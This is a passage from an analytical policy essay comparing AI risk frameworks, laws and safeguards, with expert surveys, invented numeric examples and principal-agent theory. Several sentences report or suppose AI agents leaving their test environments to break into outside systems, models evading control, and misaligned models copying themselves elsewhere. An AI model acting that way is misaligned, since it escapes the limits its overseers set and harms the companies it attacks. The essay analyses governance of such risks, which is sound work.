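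New York is stricter in other ways. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), companies must report an incident within 72 hours and can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for breaking their own frameworks. New York's clause on models that evade control is narrower than California's, because it covers a model only if it does so "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This wording is circular, since the clause is part of the definition of catastrophic risk.

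Two states with similar rules can influence practice across the industry. OpenAI already uses California's figures in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for the EU as well. A definition that state legislators chose for a transparency law may therefore affect which harms a company's staff look for wherever it operates.

### Enforcement in Europe and proposals in Congress

The EU's AI Act is broad and binding. It bans a few uses of AI, regulates high-risk products such as recruitment software, requires some systems to disclose that they are AI, and sets separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,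 whichever is higher.

The 2026 cases in which AI agents broke into outside systems were among the first matters the Commission looked into. They fit the compulsory part of the EU's code of practice unusually well, since an agent that leaves its test environment to attack another company involves both cyber offence and loss of control. California's definition requires a certain amount of damage from one incident, such as 51 victims. The EU's depends on what a model can do and how widely the effects could spread, so the Commission could ask questions before that much harm had occurred.

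The choice of first cases still favours sudden harms such as break-ins, which have a date, a victim and logs that an inspector can request. Nobody can point to a comparable moment when a model used by thousands of recruiters became discriminatory. The Act protects against such diffuse harms mainly through its rules for high-risk products, which EU lawmakers have postponed.

As of early December 2026, the US Congress was considering several proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. A federal definition could spread to the states. California's officials must consider federal thresholds when they review who counts as a frontier developer, and both states can accept compliance with suitable federal rules in place of some of their own reporting duties. If Congress copied the single-incident rule, frontier AI laws across the country would largely leave out harm that accumulates.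 A broader federal definition would give the states a model for widening theirs.

### Design, elections and security politics

Several official bodies dropped bias and other social harms from their AI work in 2025 and 2026. The causes differed, so it doesn't follow that merged frameworks tend to displace diffuse harms.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. When the institute opened in 2023, its stated priorities included AI's effects on society.

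The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In July the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its main 2023 risk management framework. If NIST also removed them from its generative AI profile, the change would affect at least three of the profile's twelve headings: information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias.

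The election is by far the best explanation for this instruction. The new administration had campaigned on all three topics. NIST's own method doesn't explain the instruction, because NIST chose risks for the profile based on whether there was evidence for them, and the evidence for biased AI hadn't disappeared between 2024 and 2025.

The British case is less clear. The same Labour government was in office before and after the change, so an election can't be the direct cause. The announcement came three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and it matched American priorities. This suggests that security politics and perhaps a wish to stay close to Washington influenced the change, but doesn't prove that either did. The government also had a practical argument, since an institute with access to secret intelligence can contribute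 more to research on weapons than on bias, which universities can study well.

Design explains more about which harms the International AI Safety Report covers. Once Bengio's team had decided to cover only risks at the frontier, bias, privacy and copyright were obvious topics to cut. Politics could have influenced that decision. The British institute that had stopped focusing on bias helped run the report's secretariat, and the United States, which had a representative on the advisory panel for the first edition, is missing from the countries listed in the second. But the writers had full discretion over the content, and they kept sections on jobs and autonomy that have little to do with national security.

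California's single-incident rule is the clearest example of a law's design determining which harms it covers. The definition legislators wrote excludes separate deaths, regardless of who is governor or what the evidence about those deaths shows.

The distinction affects how a harm can be put back on the list. A new government can reverse a political instruction in a day, and the same experts can go back to work under the old heading. But under a rule that counts only single incidents, more evidence of biased lending or deaths from bad advice won't help until someone changes the rule.

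### Whether breadth costs legal force

| Framework | Harms covered | How it ranks them | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile, 2024 | Twelve risks, mostly malicious and accidental | Alphabetical order | Voluntary |
| China's framework 3.0, 2026 | All three kinds | Grades uses by setting, intelligence and scale | Advisory, but a yardstick for regulators |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Eight topics, two of them systemic in the broad sense | No ranking, but only emerging risks qualify | None |
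| *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, 2026 | Five areas covering all three kinds | Urgency and potential consequences | None |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Weapons, unsupervised attacks and crimes, loss of control | More than 50 victims or $1 billion from a single incident | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2026 | Nearly the same as California | Nearly the same as California | Binding from January 2027 |
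| EU AI Act, 2024 | Threats to health, safety and fundamental rights, from both products and models | Tiers for products, separate rules for the most capable models | Binding, in stages |

Broad lists of harms tend to be advisory, while narrow lists tend to be binding. One reason is that courts need tests they can apply, and "more than 50 people in a single incident" is far easier to apply than "harm to social trust". Another is that each harm added to a binding law gives some company a reason to oppose the law, whereas adding a heading to voluntary guidance places little burden on anyone.

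The pattern is only a loose one, though. The International AI Safety Report became narrower without becoming more binding. State laws on discrimination and China's rules on human-like chatbots show that lawmakers can write enforceable rules about harms that are neither sudden nor catastrophic. They usually give each harm its own law. The EU AI Act is the largest exception, but in practice it is closer to several narrow laws in one document than to NIST's list with fines attached, because it sets different duties for a biased recruitment tool and a model that can help build a weapon.

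## Whether shared safeguards are weak safeguards

One worry about covering several kinds of harm in one framework is that it leads people to choose lowest-common-denominator mitigations. Incident reporting can help with nearly every harm on a list, whereas a filter that blocks questions about pathogens helps with one. A committee whose members focus on different harms may choose reporting because it helps with each member's concern, even if the filter would save more lives.

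This criticism holds only if people working from a merged framework favour measures that address many categories of harm, and those measures prevent less harm than others they could have taken with the same resources. If incident reporting prevented the most harm, for example, they would be right to favour it. Merged frameworks also do not always favour broad measures. OpenAI, for instance, ties particular safeguards to particular capability thresholds.

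### How common measures work on each kind of harm

| Measure | Malicious harm | Accidental harm | Structural harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Warns other companies about a new scam or a trick for getting round safeguards | Reveals repeated failures so that engineers can fix them | Weak, because a gradual harm may never produce an incident |
| Outside audits | Test whether users can defeat the safeguards | Find faults the developer missed or had reason to overlook | Can examine a company's incentives but not change its market |
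| Documentation | Does little to stop attackers | Tells customers where a model is unreliable | Gives regulators some evidence about how companies build and use AI |
| Misuse filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | Catch some harmful answers nobody asked for | Almost no effect |
| Security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Stops thieves from copying a model and removing its safeguards | Makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere | Unclear, since it also protects the leading company's advantage |
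| Competition and labour policy | Little direct effect | Can ease the pressure to release a model too early | Limits market power or supports people who lose their jobs |

Incident reports, audits and documentation mostly produce information, which makes people safer only if someone acts on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a hospital software company. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. An outside audit might have caught this sooner, but it would have helped patients only if Epic had then improved the tool or hospitals had stopped relying on it.

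A filter works more directly than incident reporting, but only against what its designers expected. They learn what to expect partly from incident reports, so if a company bought a filter and skipped the reporting, the filter would probably catch less each year. Reporting can seem weak on its own but still be very useful to a company that has other safeguards to improve.

Competition and labour policy is the only measure in the table that mainly addresses structural harm. It is also the only one an AI developer can't carry out, because it takes a government to break up a monopoly or pay for retraining.

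### Choosing two measures out of four

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government expects 100 units each of structural and accidental harm and 400 of malicious harm. It can afford two of four equally priced measures. Incident reporting would cut all three kinds of harm by 10 per cent. Audits would cut accidental and malicious harm by 20 per cent, a misuse filter would cut malicious harm by 60 per cent, and a competition measure would cut structural harm by 40 per cent.

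| Measure | Structural harm prevented | Accidental harm prevented | Malicious harm prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 10 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Audits | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Misuse filter | 0 | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| Competition measure | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The government's choice depends on its rule:

| Rule | Measures chosen | Total harm prevented | Structural harm prevented |
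|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the most categories | Reporting and audits | 160 | 10 |
| Prevent the most harm | Filter and audits | 340 | 0 |
| Include one measure specific to structural harm | Filter and competition measure | 280 | 40 |

Choosing measures for their breadth prevents less than half as much harm as choosing the best pair, as critics predict. The best pair still includes audits, which are fairly broad, but it does nothing about structural harm. A government that insists on a measure for structural harm gives up 60 units of total harm reduction.

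These totals ignore interactions between the measures, which could change the result a lot. The filter leaves 160 units of malicious harm. If audits then prevent 20 per cent of what is left, they prevent 32 units instead of 80, and the filter and audits together prevent 292. The competition measure doesn't overlap with the filter, so those two together still prevent 280. Reserving a place for structural harm would then prevent only 12 fewer units. Audits could also make the filter more effective, for instance if auditors found flaws in it.

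The example also assumes that the filter works very well. If it cut malicious harm by less than 25 per cent, audits would prevent more harm in total, and if it cut it by less than 15 per cent, even incident reporting would prevent more. So the argument for specific measures depends on how much each one reduces harm, and the evidence on that is poor.

### What experts say about effectiveness

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed experts on 27 measures that developers of the largest models could take. They invited 303 people with expertise in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons or discrimination, and 76 completed the survey. The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks that the EU's AI Act treats as systemic: disruption of critical sectors, damage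 to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health, and harmful discrimination.

The table shows the share of experts who agreed, in the risk area where each measure did worst and the one where it did best:

| Measure | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70% | 86% |
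| Whistleblower protections | 66% | 75% |
| Outside audits before release | 62% | 87% |
| Red lines set by a third party | 51% | 78% |
| Filters on requests and answers | 51% | 84% |

On these figures, shared safeguards don't look weak. Incident reporting did better than filters even when each is judged in its best area.

However, the survey measured how many experts think a measure works, not how much harm they think it prevents. All 76 could have agreed that reporting reduces a risk while believing that it does so by only a few per cent. The experts also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This assumption probably makes reporting and audits in particular look more effective than they would be in practice, since their value depends heavily on someone following up. One expert warned that a poorly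 managed reporting system could produce too much information.

In a better test, researchers would give experts a fixed budget and ask them to estimate what percentage of each harm every measure would prevent. They could then compare the package of measures that addressed the most categories with the one that prevented the most harm, as in the invented example.

Uuk and colleagues' recommendations offer some evidence that people select for breadth. They chose eight priority measures by how often experts put a measure in their top ten and how strongly experts agreed with it across all four risk areas. A measure that every expert thought excellent against weapons but useless against discrimination would do badly on the second criterion. Filters still made the list, although barely half the experts thought they would work in the area where filters were rated lowest, so the method did not exclude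 narrower measures.

A specific measure can also be weak. Before the main survey, 15 workshop participants rated the effectiveness of 37 measures. Labels for AI-generated content, restrictions on deepfakes, and limits on users with a history of misuse were among the five rated lowest. One participant called the labels "narrowly useful" because bad actors could turn to open-source models, and another pointed out that banned users could easily open new accounts. No measure, broad or narrow, got the top rating from a majority.

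#### Broad measures that favour sudden harms

The experts' written comments suggest that several measures that seem to apply to every harm work better against sudden, concrete ones. Some experts thought that risk assessments before release suited weapons and attacks on infrastructure better than effects on democracy, because the first two are easier for testers to define. Safety drills were thought to suit emergencies but not bias. Several experts doubted that anyone could set a workable red line for bias or damage to democracy. One thought that even incident reporting, the most popular measure, worked better for discrete harms than for cumulative ones.

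There were exceptions. Many experts thought carefully selecting training data would help against discrimination, and some thought whistleblower protections would too. Some also supported giving outside researchers access to models, since minority groups could then test for bias cheaply. But a framework with only the most popular shared measures could still neglect diffuse harms, even if every measure officially covered them.

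Structural harm is mostly missing from the survey. None of the 27 measures concerned competition or labour policy, because Uuk and colleagues asked only about what developers could do. They also acknowledged that they had not approached experts on AI and labour markets. When they invited further suggestions, respondents proposed taxing technology companies and using intellectual property controls to deal with job disruption. Nobody rated these policies, so we can't use the survey to judge whether they would outperform audits.

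### What the catalogues contain

A year later, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, collected 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. They sorted them into 23 types, some of which were far more common than others:

| Type of measure | Number | Share of all 831 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 15% |
| Risk management | 125 | 15% |
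| Security for models and infrastructure | 32 | 4% |
| Incident reporting | 30 | 4% |
| Assessment of effects on society | 28 | 3% |
| Making models follow human values and intentions | 9 | 1% |

Nearly a third of the entries concern finding and managing risks in general. No type covers competition or labour policy. The closest type is the assessment of effects on society, which might show that a model will put people out of work, but such an assessment would not help those people find new jobs.

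Saeri and colleagues considered sorting the measures by the risk each one addresses, but found that more of them fitted a scheme based on the stages of an AI system's life and on whether a measure targets technology or people. Many entries didn't specify a risk, which makes it hard for a company to know which measures it needs. We would expect such gaps if people wrote frameworks by listing things that sound useful for everything.

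The catalogue is much weaker evidence that the measures are poor. Saeri and colleagues didn't assess effectiveness or cost, and a measure that appears in only one document may be the best. As with lists of risks, the totals depend on how finely each document divides its advice. Two of the 13 documents, NIST's generative AI profile and a set of safety processes from the British government, supplied 373 of the 831 entries, or 45 per cent. Most of the documents are meant for companies that build or deploy powerful models, so there was little reason to include advice for a competition authority.

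A more direct estimate comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the expert survey of catastrophic risks. Four of the risks show how far the experts expected "pragmatic" safeguards to cut the chance of a catastrophe within five years:

| Risk | Current practices continue | With pragmatic safeguards | Approximate reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
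| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive pressure between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The last two risks are structural, and the experts expected safeguards to achieve more against competitive pressure than against weapons, so structural harm isn't beyond the reach of practical measures. But the survey described the safeguards only as pragmatic and cost-effective, so some experts may have pictured better audits and others an international agreement to slow down. The survey included no question about which measures would work.

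The survey gives a good reason why some shared safeguards could be strong. The same model can write malware, produce disinformation and help to design a weapon, so securing or restricting that model could reduce all three dangers. Centralised power, by contrast, comes partly from economies of scale in computing and from self-reinforcing advantages. According to the survey, technical safeguards can't solve this problem, which calls for competition policy, labour protections and governance.

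### What emergency planners share

Emergency planners have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security listed 36 capabilities that police, fire, medical and other emergency services would need. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that six of these were useful only against terrorism. The other 30 also served natural or accidental disasters, although 12 of the 15 scenarios used to draw up the list were terrorist attacks.

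How much overlap there was depended on when the work took place:

| Stage | Capabilities specific to terrorism | Capabilities for all hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 5 | 0 |
| Protection | 1 | 4 |
| Response | 0 | 21 |
| Recovery | 0 | 3 |
| All stages | 0 | 2 |

Bombings and accidental explosions in buildings both require firefighters, search teams and hospital beds. One expert told GAO that managing the Pentagon site on 11 September had combined five familiar jobs: a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and crowd control. A fire brigade is not a weak safeguard just because it also puts out kitchen fires. But preventing a terrorist attack takes intelligence work that is of no use against a hurricane.

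The figure of 30 may overstate or understate the overlap. The department had instructions to plan for all hazards, and it could increase the overlap by how it drew up the list. For example, it combined the response to weapons of mass destruction with the response to ordinary chemical spills, which GAO noted made that capability an all-hazards one by definition. On the other hand, protecting infrastructure counted as specific to terrorism, although shatterproof glass helps in a storm as well as a bombing. GAO also counted capabilities without measuring how many lives each would save.

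The difference between prevention and response probably carries over to AI. If an intruder shuts down a hospital's computers, the staff need working backups whether the intruder is a criminal or an AI agent that has escaped its test environment. But preventing the two break-ins takes different measures, such as checks on customers for the criminal and a more secure test environment for the agent. A merged framework should therefore lose more by sharing prevention measures than by sharing response and recovery measures.

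Emergency planning is a less useful guide to structural harm. All 36 capabilities were for large emergencies, and a monopoly or a slow loss of privacy has no single moment when emergency services could respond.

### The case for resilience

The strongest shared measures may be those that make society more resilient, or better able to absorb shocks, adapt and recover. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many approaches to AI risk focus on finding dangerous capabilities and controlling how companies develop and release them. It proposed a three-step cycle by which society could also adapt as AI spreads.

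In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a "broad portfolio of defenses", in which aligning models with human intentions is only one part. They describe resilience as "the most neglected component today", and part of their reasoning is that highly capable models will continue to be widely available. If so, an attacker can get around one company's filters by using somebody else's model. Spare hospital beds and good fraud detection at banks would help whichever model the attacker used.

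People often defend broad measures on the grounds that nobody knows which harm will be largest. That argument is weaker than it sounds. Return to the invented example, and suppose that one kind of harm will amount to 400 units and the other two to 100 each, with an equal chance that any of the three is the large one. These are the results for each measure on its own:

| Measure | If malicious harm is largest | If accidental harm is largest | If structural harm is largest | Average |
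|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Audits | 100 | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Misuse filter | 240 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Competition measure | 40 | 40 | 160 | 80 |

The filter has the highest average, although it targets the largest harm only a third of the time, and its worst result equals that of reporting. A measure that works very well on one harm can beat a modest one that works on all of them, even when nobody knows which harm matters most.

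The case for broad safeguards is stronger when specific ones might fail. In the original example, malicious harm is 400 units and audits prevent 100 units of harm. If the filter prevents only 40 when attackers can switch to an unfiltered model, it needs more than a 30 per cent chance of working as planned to do better than audits on average. For some kinds of misuse, freely downloadable models may already have reduced that chance to below 30 per cent. A filter designed for pathogens will also do nothing about a harm nobody listed, while a working incident-reporting system might at least reveal it.

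#### Where a harm needs its own barrier

Resilience has limits too. *Small models, big threats* (2026) points out that defensive AI has shown promise against fake media and cyberattacks, but may work poorly against threats where attackers have a greater advantage. Even where defence should win in theory, a firm may lack the money or skilled staff to put it in place. Individuals may have even less, and the relatives of a bank's elderly customers can't afford the cloned-voice detection that the bank probably can.

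A deadly, fast-spreading pathogen is the clearest case for a specific barrier. Extra hospital beds would save some people after an outbreak began, but stopping anyone from making the pathogen would be far better. One way is for companies that make synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), the US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening.

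That paper counts DNA screening as a resilience measure, which shows how loosely people use the word. Screening is as specific as any filter and does nothing about fraud or biased lending. A government that promised to "invest in resilience" could spend all the money on general preparedness and leave DNA orders unscreened. It would need to specify which barriers it wanted as well as how much it would spend.

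*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which deals with models that anyone can download, sensibly argues that societies have to prepare because even the strongest safeguards will let some threats through, but that preparation must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern AI. It urges them to prepare now, while the threats are still fairly limited. Some of the time to prepare infrastructure may already have passed. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is becoming integral to essential services in the United States faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. An electricity company that hands more decisions to AI may also lose the staff who know how to run the grid without it.

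Resilience can partly protect against structural harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has a programme that studies risks such as financial instability caused by many autonomous agents acting at once, which could happen without any of them malfunctioning. Unemployment insurance and retraining can help people through a loss of work, whatever caused it. But they don't stop one company from controlling the models that replaced those workers, or from using its profits to buy the next competitor. Only a measure aimed at market power would, and neither Uuk and colleagues' 27 measures nor the 23 types in Saeri and colleagues' catalogue include one.

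## Whether work on one kind of harm displaces work on another

A measure against market power needs staff and money, which might come from work on pathogens or biased software. Critics of merged frameworks often assume that attention and resources given to one harm are taken from another. This could happen in three ways. News about one harm might make the public care less about another. Work on one harm might draw researchers away from another, or keep them from starting on it. An organisation might also move staff and money from one harm to another. Evidence about public concern is a poor guide to budgets, because people can worry about many harms at once, while an organisation has limited staff and money.

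### The distraction argument in both directions

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, quotes the editorial's view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee similarly thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. An earlier Lords inquiry had made nearly the opposite complaint, that Britain's risk assessment was biased against unlikely disasters.

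The best version of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments can deal with only a few AI problems at a time. A parliament that spends a session on rogue AI may never get to biased hiring software.
2. Human extinction outranks everything else in a comparison by severity, however thin the evidence for it.
3. AI companies have reasons to encourage the comparison. Talk of superhuman machines makes their products look powerful, and rules about future models cost them less than rules about the ones they sell now.
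4. So people whom AI already harms get help later, or not at all.

Work on present harms can also displace preparation for a catastrophe. New complaints arrive every week, so officials who wait until those harms are under control may never start preparing. Companies could find a focus on present harms convenient too, since they can publish falling counts of abusive images while they train a more dangerous model.

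Both versions deserve to be taken seriously, but the first step is weaker than it seems. California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risk, yet most US state laws and proposals on AI still deal with subjects such as bias. The third step gives a reason to distrust companies' motives, but not to think the danger is imaginary.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* replies that concern about one AI harm usually strengthens concern about others, though it concedes that people sometimes use one to push another aside. This is partly right. A voter who hears that a company ignored warnings about its chatbot's effect on teenagers will probably trust the company less with a model that can design pathogens. Outside audits and incident reporting can also help reduce both kinds of harm. But the argument applies better to opinions and to laws with several purposes than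 to a fixed budget.

People in poorer countries may be neglected whichever kind of harm gets more attention. The article on the UN compact argues that neither the dispute over utopia and doom nor the focus on immediate harms properly captures what AI could do to them.

### What alarming headlines do to public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned each person to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style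 of the *New York Times* so that the tone would not differ between groups.

Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how ratings in the existential-risk group differed from those in the control group. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses.

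| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
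| Immediate harms are likely | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms would matter | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.05 |
| Immediate harms would matter | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about extinction made people take it more seriously, and in the first study they also made people take immediate harms more seriously. The only result suggesting distraction came from the second study, where people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. That effect was borderline after the adjustment and disappeared in the larger third study. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

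In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* took the study as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. That conclusion is too strong, because five headlines on one afternoon are little exposure compared with years of news coverage, which the control group had also seen. Failing to find a consistent effect also doesn't prove that there is none.

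The main limitation is that respondents didn't have to choose between risks. They could rate both immediate and existential risks at 9 out of 10, whereas money spent on one can't be spent on the other. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policies and for a petition, which is a little closer to action, but they based their published test of distraction on the three ratings. The people who read the headlines also don't set budgets, and the strongest version of the distraction argument is about ministers, funders and company managers. A critic could therefore accept every number in the table and still hold that version.

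Public concern could more easily draw attention away from tail risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. They write that campaigns about extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigners, so they have a professional interest in messages that move people. If they are right, politicians who follow public opinion will tend to start with harms that voters can picture in their own lives. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophe might then do better to campaign on jobs and hope the resulting laws also reduce catastrophic risk.

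### Two research fields that seldom meet

Researchers who study AI harms have long worked in two camps. AI ethics developed around fairness, discrimination and the treatment of workers, and AI safety around the reliability and control of increasingly capable systems. Neither camp corresponds neatly to malicious, accidental or structural harm. Both study misuse, and both study accidental harms, such as those from a biased loan model in AI ethics or a robot that ignores its instructions in AI safety.

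*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines 3,555 papers to see how much the ethics and safety camps engage with each other. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, and the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other camp's positions and how far it combined the two camps' concerns.

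By this measure, 95.4 per cent of the papers did not engage substantially with the other camp. The other 163 fell into three groups. In 32 papers, the researchers rejected the other side's view of the problem, for example by arguing that talk of future threats obscures harm that AI already does. In 72, they put both sets of concerns side by side without really connecting them. In 59, they tried to work on a shared problem while being open about disagreements.

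| | AI ethics papers | AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer to the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Reject its view of the problem | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Set both concerns side by side | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Work on a shared problem | 1.2% | 2.1% |

The language model's scores are rough. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers by hand, their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the final level of agreement isn't an independent check. But the error would have to be very large for the true share to be below half rather than near 95 per cent.

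Open hostility is therefore rare in research papers. A more common problem is that researchers ignore each other. That may only reflect specialisation, since most technical papers ignore most neighbouring subjects, and the study doesn't compare this divide with one between, say, two branches of medicine. A fairness researcher who never mentions loss of control hasn't necessarily taken funding from those who study it. The nearly equal numbers of papers also don't mean that the camps are equally large, because the counts depend on which conferences and laboratories Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included.

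When researchers working on different harms ignore each other, their work can suffer even if no funding shifts between them. One paper in the collection notes that methods for reducing toxic output can bias a language model against marginalised groups, so a safeguard against one harm can make another worse. Another proves that it is harder to make a system both robust and private than to achieve either alone. Researchers who know only one side of such a conflict won't notice it. Yet none of the 59 papers on shared problems dealt with robustness against attacks, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Only six of the 163 papers considered whether many AI systems could be dangerous together even if each is safe alone.

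The camps agree most readily about one structural cause of harm, competitive races between developers or states. About one in seven of the papers in each of the three small groups discussed these races, and those papers largely agreed that racing weakens safety precautions. They differed mainly over whether any agreement to slow down could be credible. If a merged framework brought the two camps together, their first common project might be on racing.

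Determining whether one field grows at the other's expense requires figures on grants and jobs by type of harm, and good public ones are scarce. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study, though they suspect it may be a main cause of the hostility that does exist. Even a record of grants would need careful interpretation. If funding for both fields doubled, ethics could still have lost out, because its funding might have tripled without the competition.

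### One worker and two tasks

Displacement is most likely inside an organisation, where people share a budget and a manager. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed how it can happen even when nobody wants it to. One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't measure.

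In the simplest version of the model, one worker has two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them.

1. The worker gets tired according to the total number of hours, so an hour of either task costs the worker the same.
2. The worker will do some work, say 40 hours a week, for a fixed wage, and doesn't mind how the employer divides those hours.
3. Now the employer adds a bonus for measured output. An hour moved from the unmeasured task to the measured one earns the worker more and costs nothing extra.
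4. So the worker moves every hour, however small the bonus is.

In an invented example, a worker has two tasks, each useless without the other, so the value of the work is the hours on one multiplied by the hours on the other. On a fixed wage, the worker spends 20 hours on each, for a value of 400. A bonus for the measured task leads the worker to spend 50 hours on it and none on the other, for a value of 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that if the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay no bonus, even though the worker would respond to one.

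Real workers rarely abandon a task completely. In a milder version of the model, the worker keeps doing some unmeasured work out of interest or pride, and each extra hour of the measured task displaces *d* hours of the other. If the employer can measure the first task accurately, the best bonus for an hour of it is

bonus = value of a measured hour − *d* × value of an unmeasured hour

Say a measured hour is worth £100 to the employer and an unmeasured hour £150:

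| Hours displaced (*d*) | Best bonus | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | The tasks don't compete, so the employer pays the full value |
| 0.5 | £25 | Most of the gain from the bonus is lost elsewhere |
| 1 | −£50 | The employer should discourage the measured task |
| −0.2 | £130 | Each task makes the other easier, so the employer pays extra |

The last row states the reply about complements mathematically. Whether attention to one harm hurts work on another depends on the sign of *d*, which can differ between pairs of tasks.

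Employers can also give the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when two workers put in different amounts of effort, the employer should give all the easily measured tasks to one and all the hard-to-measure ones to the other. The first can then earn a large bonus, while the second gets weaker incentives or a fixed wage. The bonus no longer draws anyone away from the hard-to-measure work, because the person doing it has no easily measured tasks to switch to. Dividing the tasks doesn't help when both are part of the same action. A factory worker who rushes neglects the quality of every piece, and the employer can't hire someone else to be careful on that worker's behalf.

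#### Which harms a safety team can count

A test of whether an AI model helps with biological weapons produces a score by a set date, and a release may depend on that score. A study of whether chatbots are wearing down public trust may produce no clear number for years. If managers praise and promote people for finishing tests before a launch, the theoretical model predicts that diffuse harms will get less attention.

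But many everyday harms are easier to count than rare disasters. A company can report how many scam accounts it closed and how many abusive images it blocked. A team that works on pandemics has no such figures to show, so an organisation that rewards visible results will neglect the rare disasters. The model predicts neglect of whatever the organisation can't measure, which could be everyday harms, rare disasters or even part of the work on a single harm. Staff with a quota of weapons tests have little reason to spend a month thinking about attacks that no test covers.

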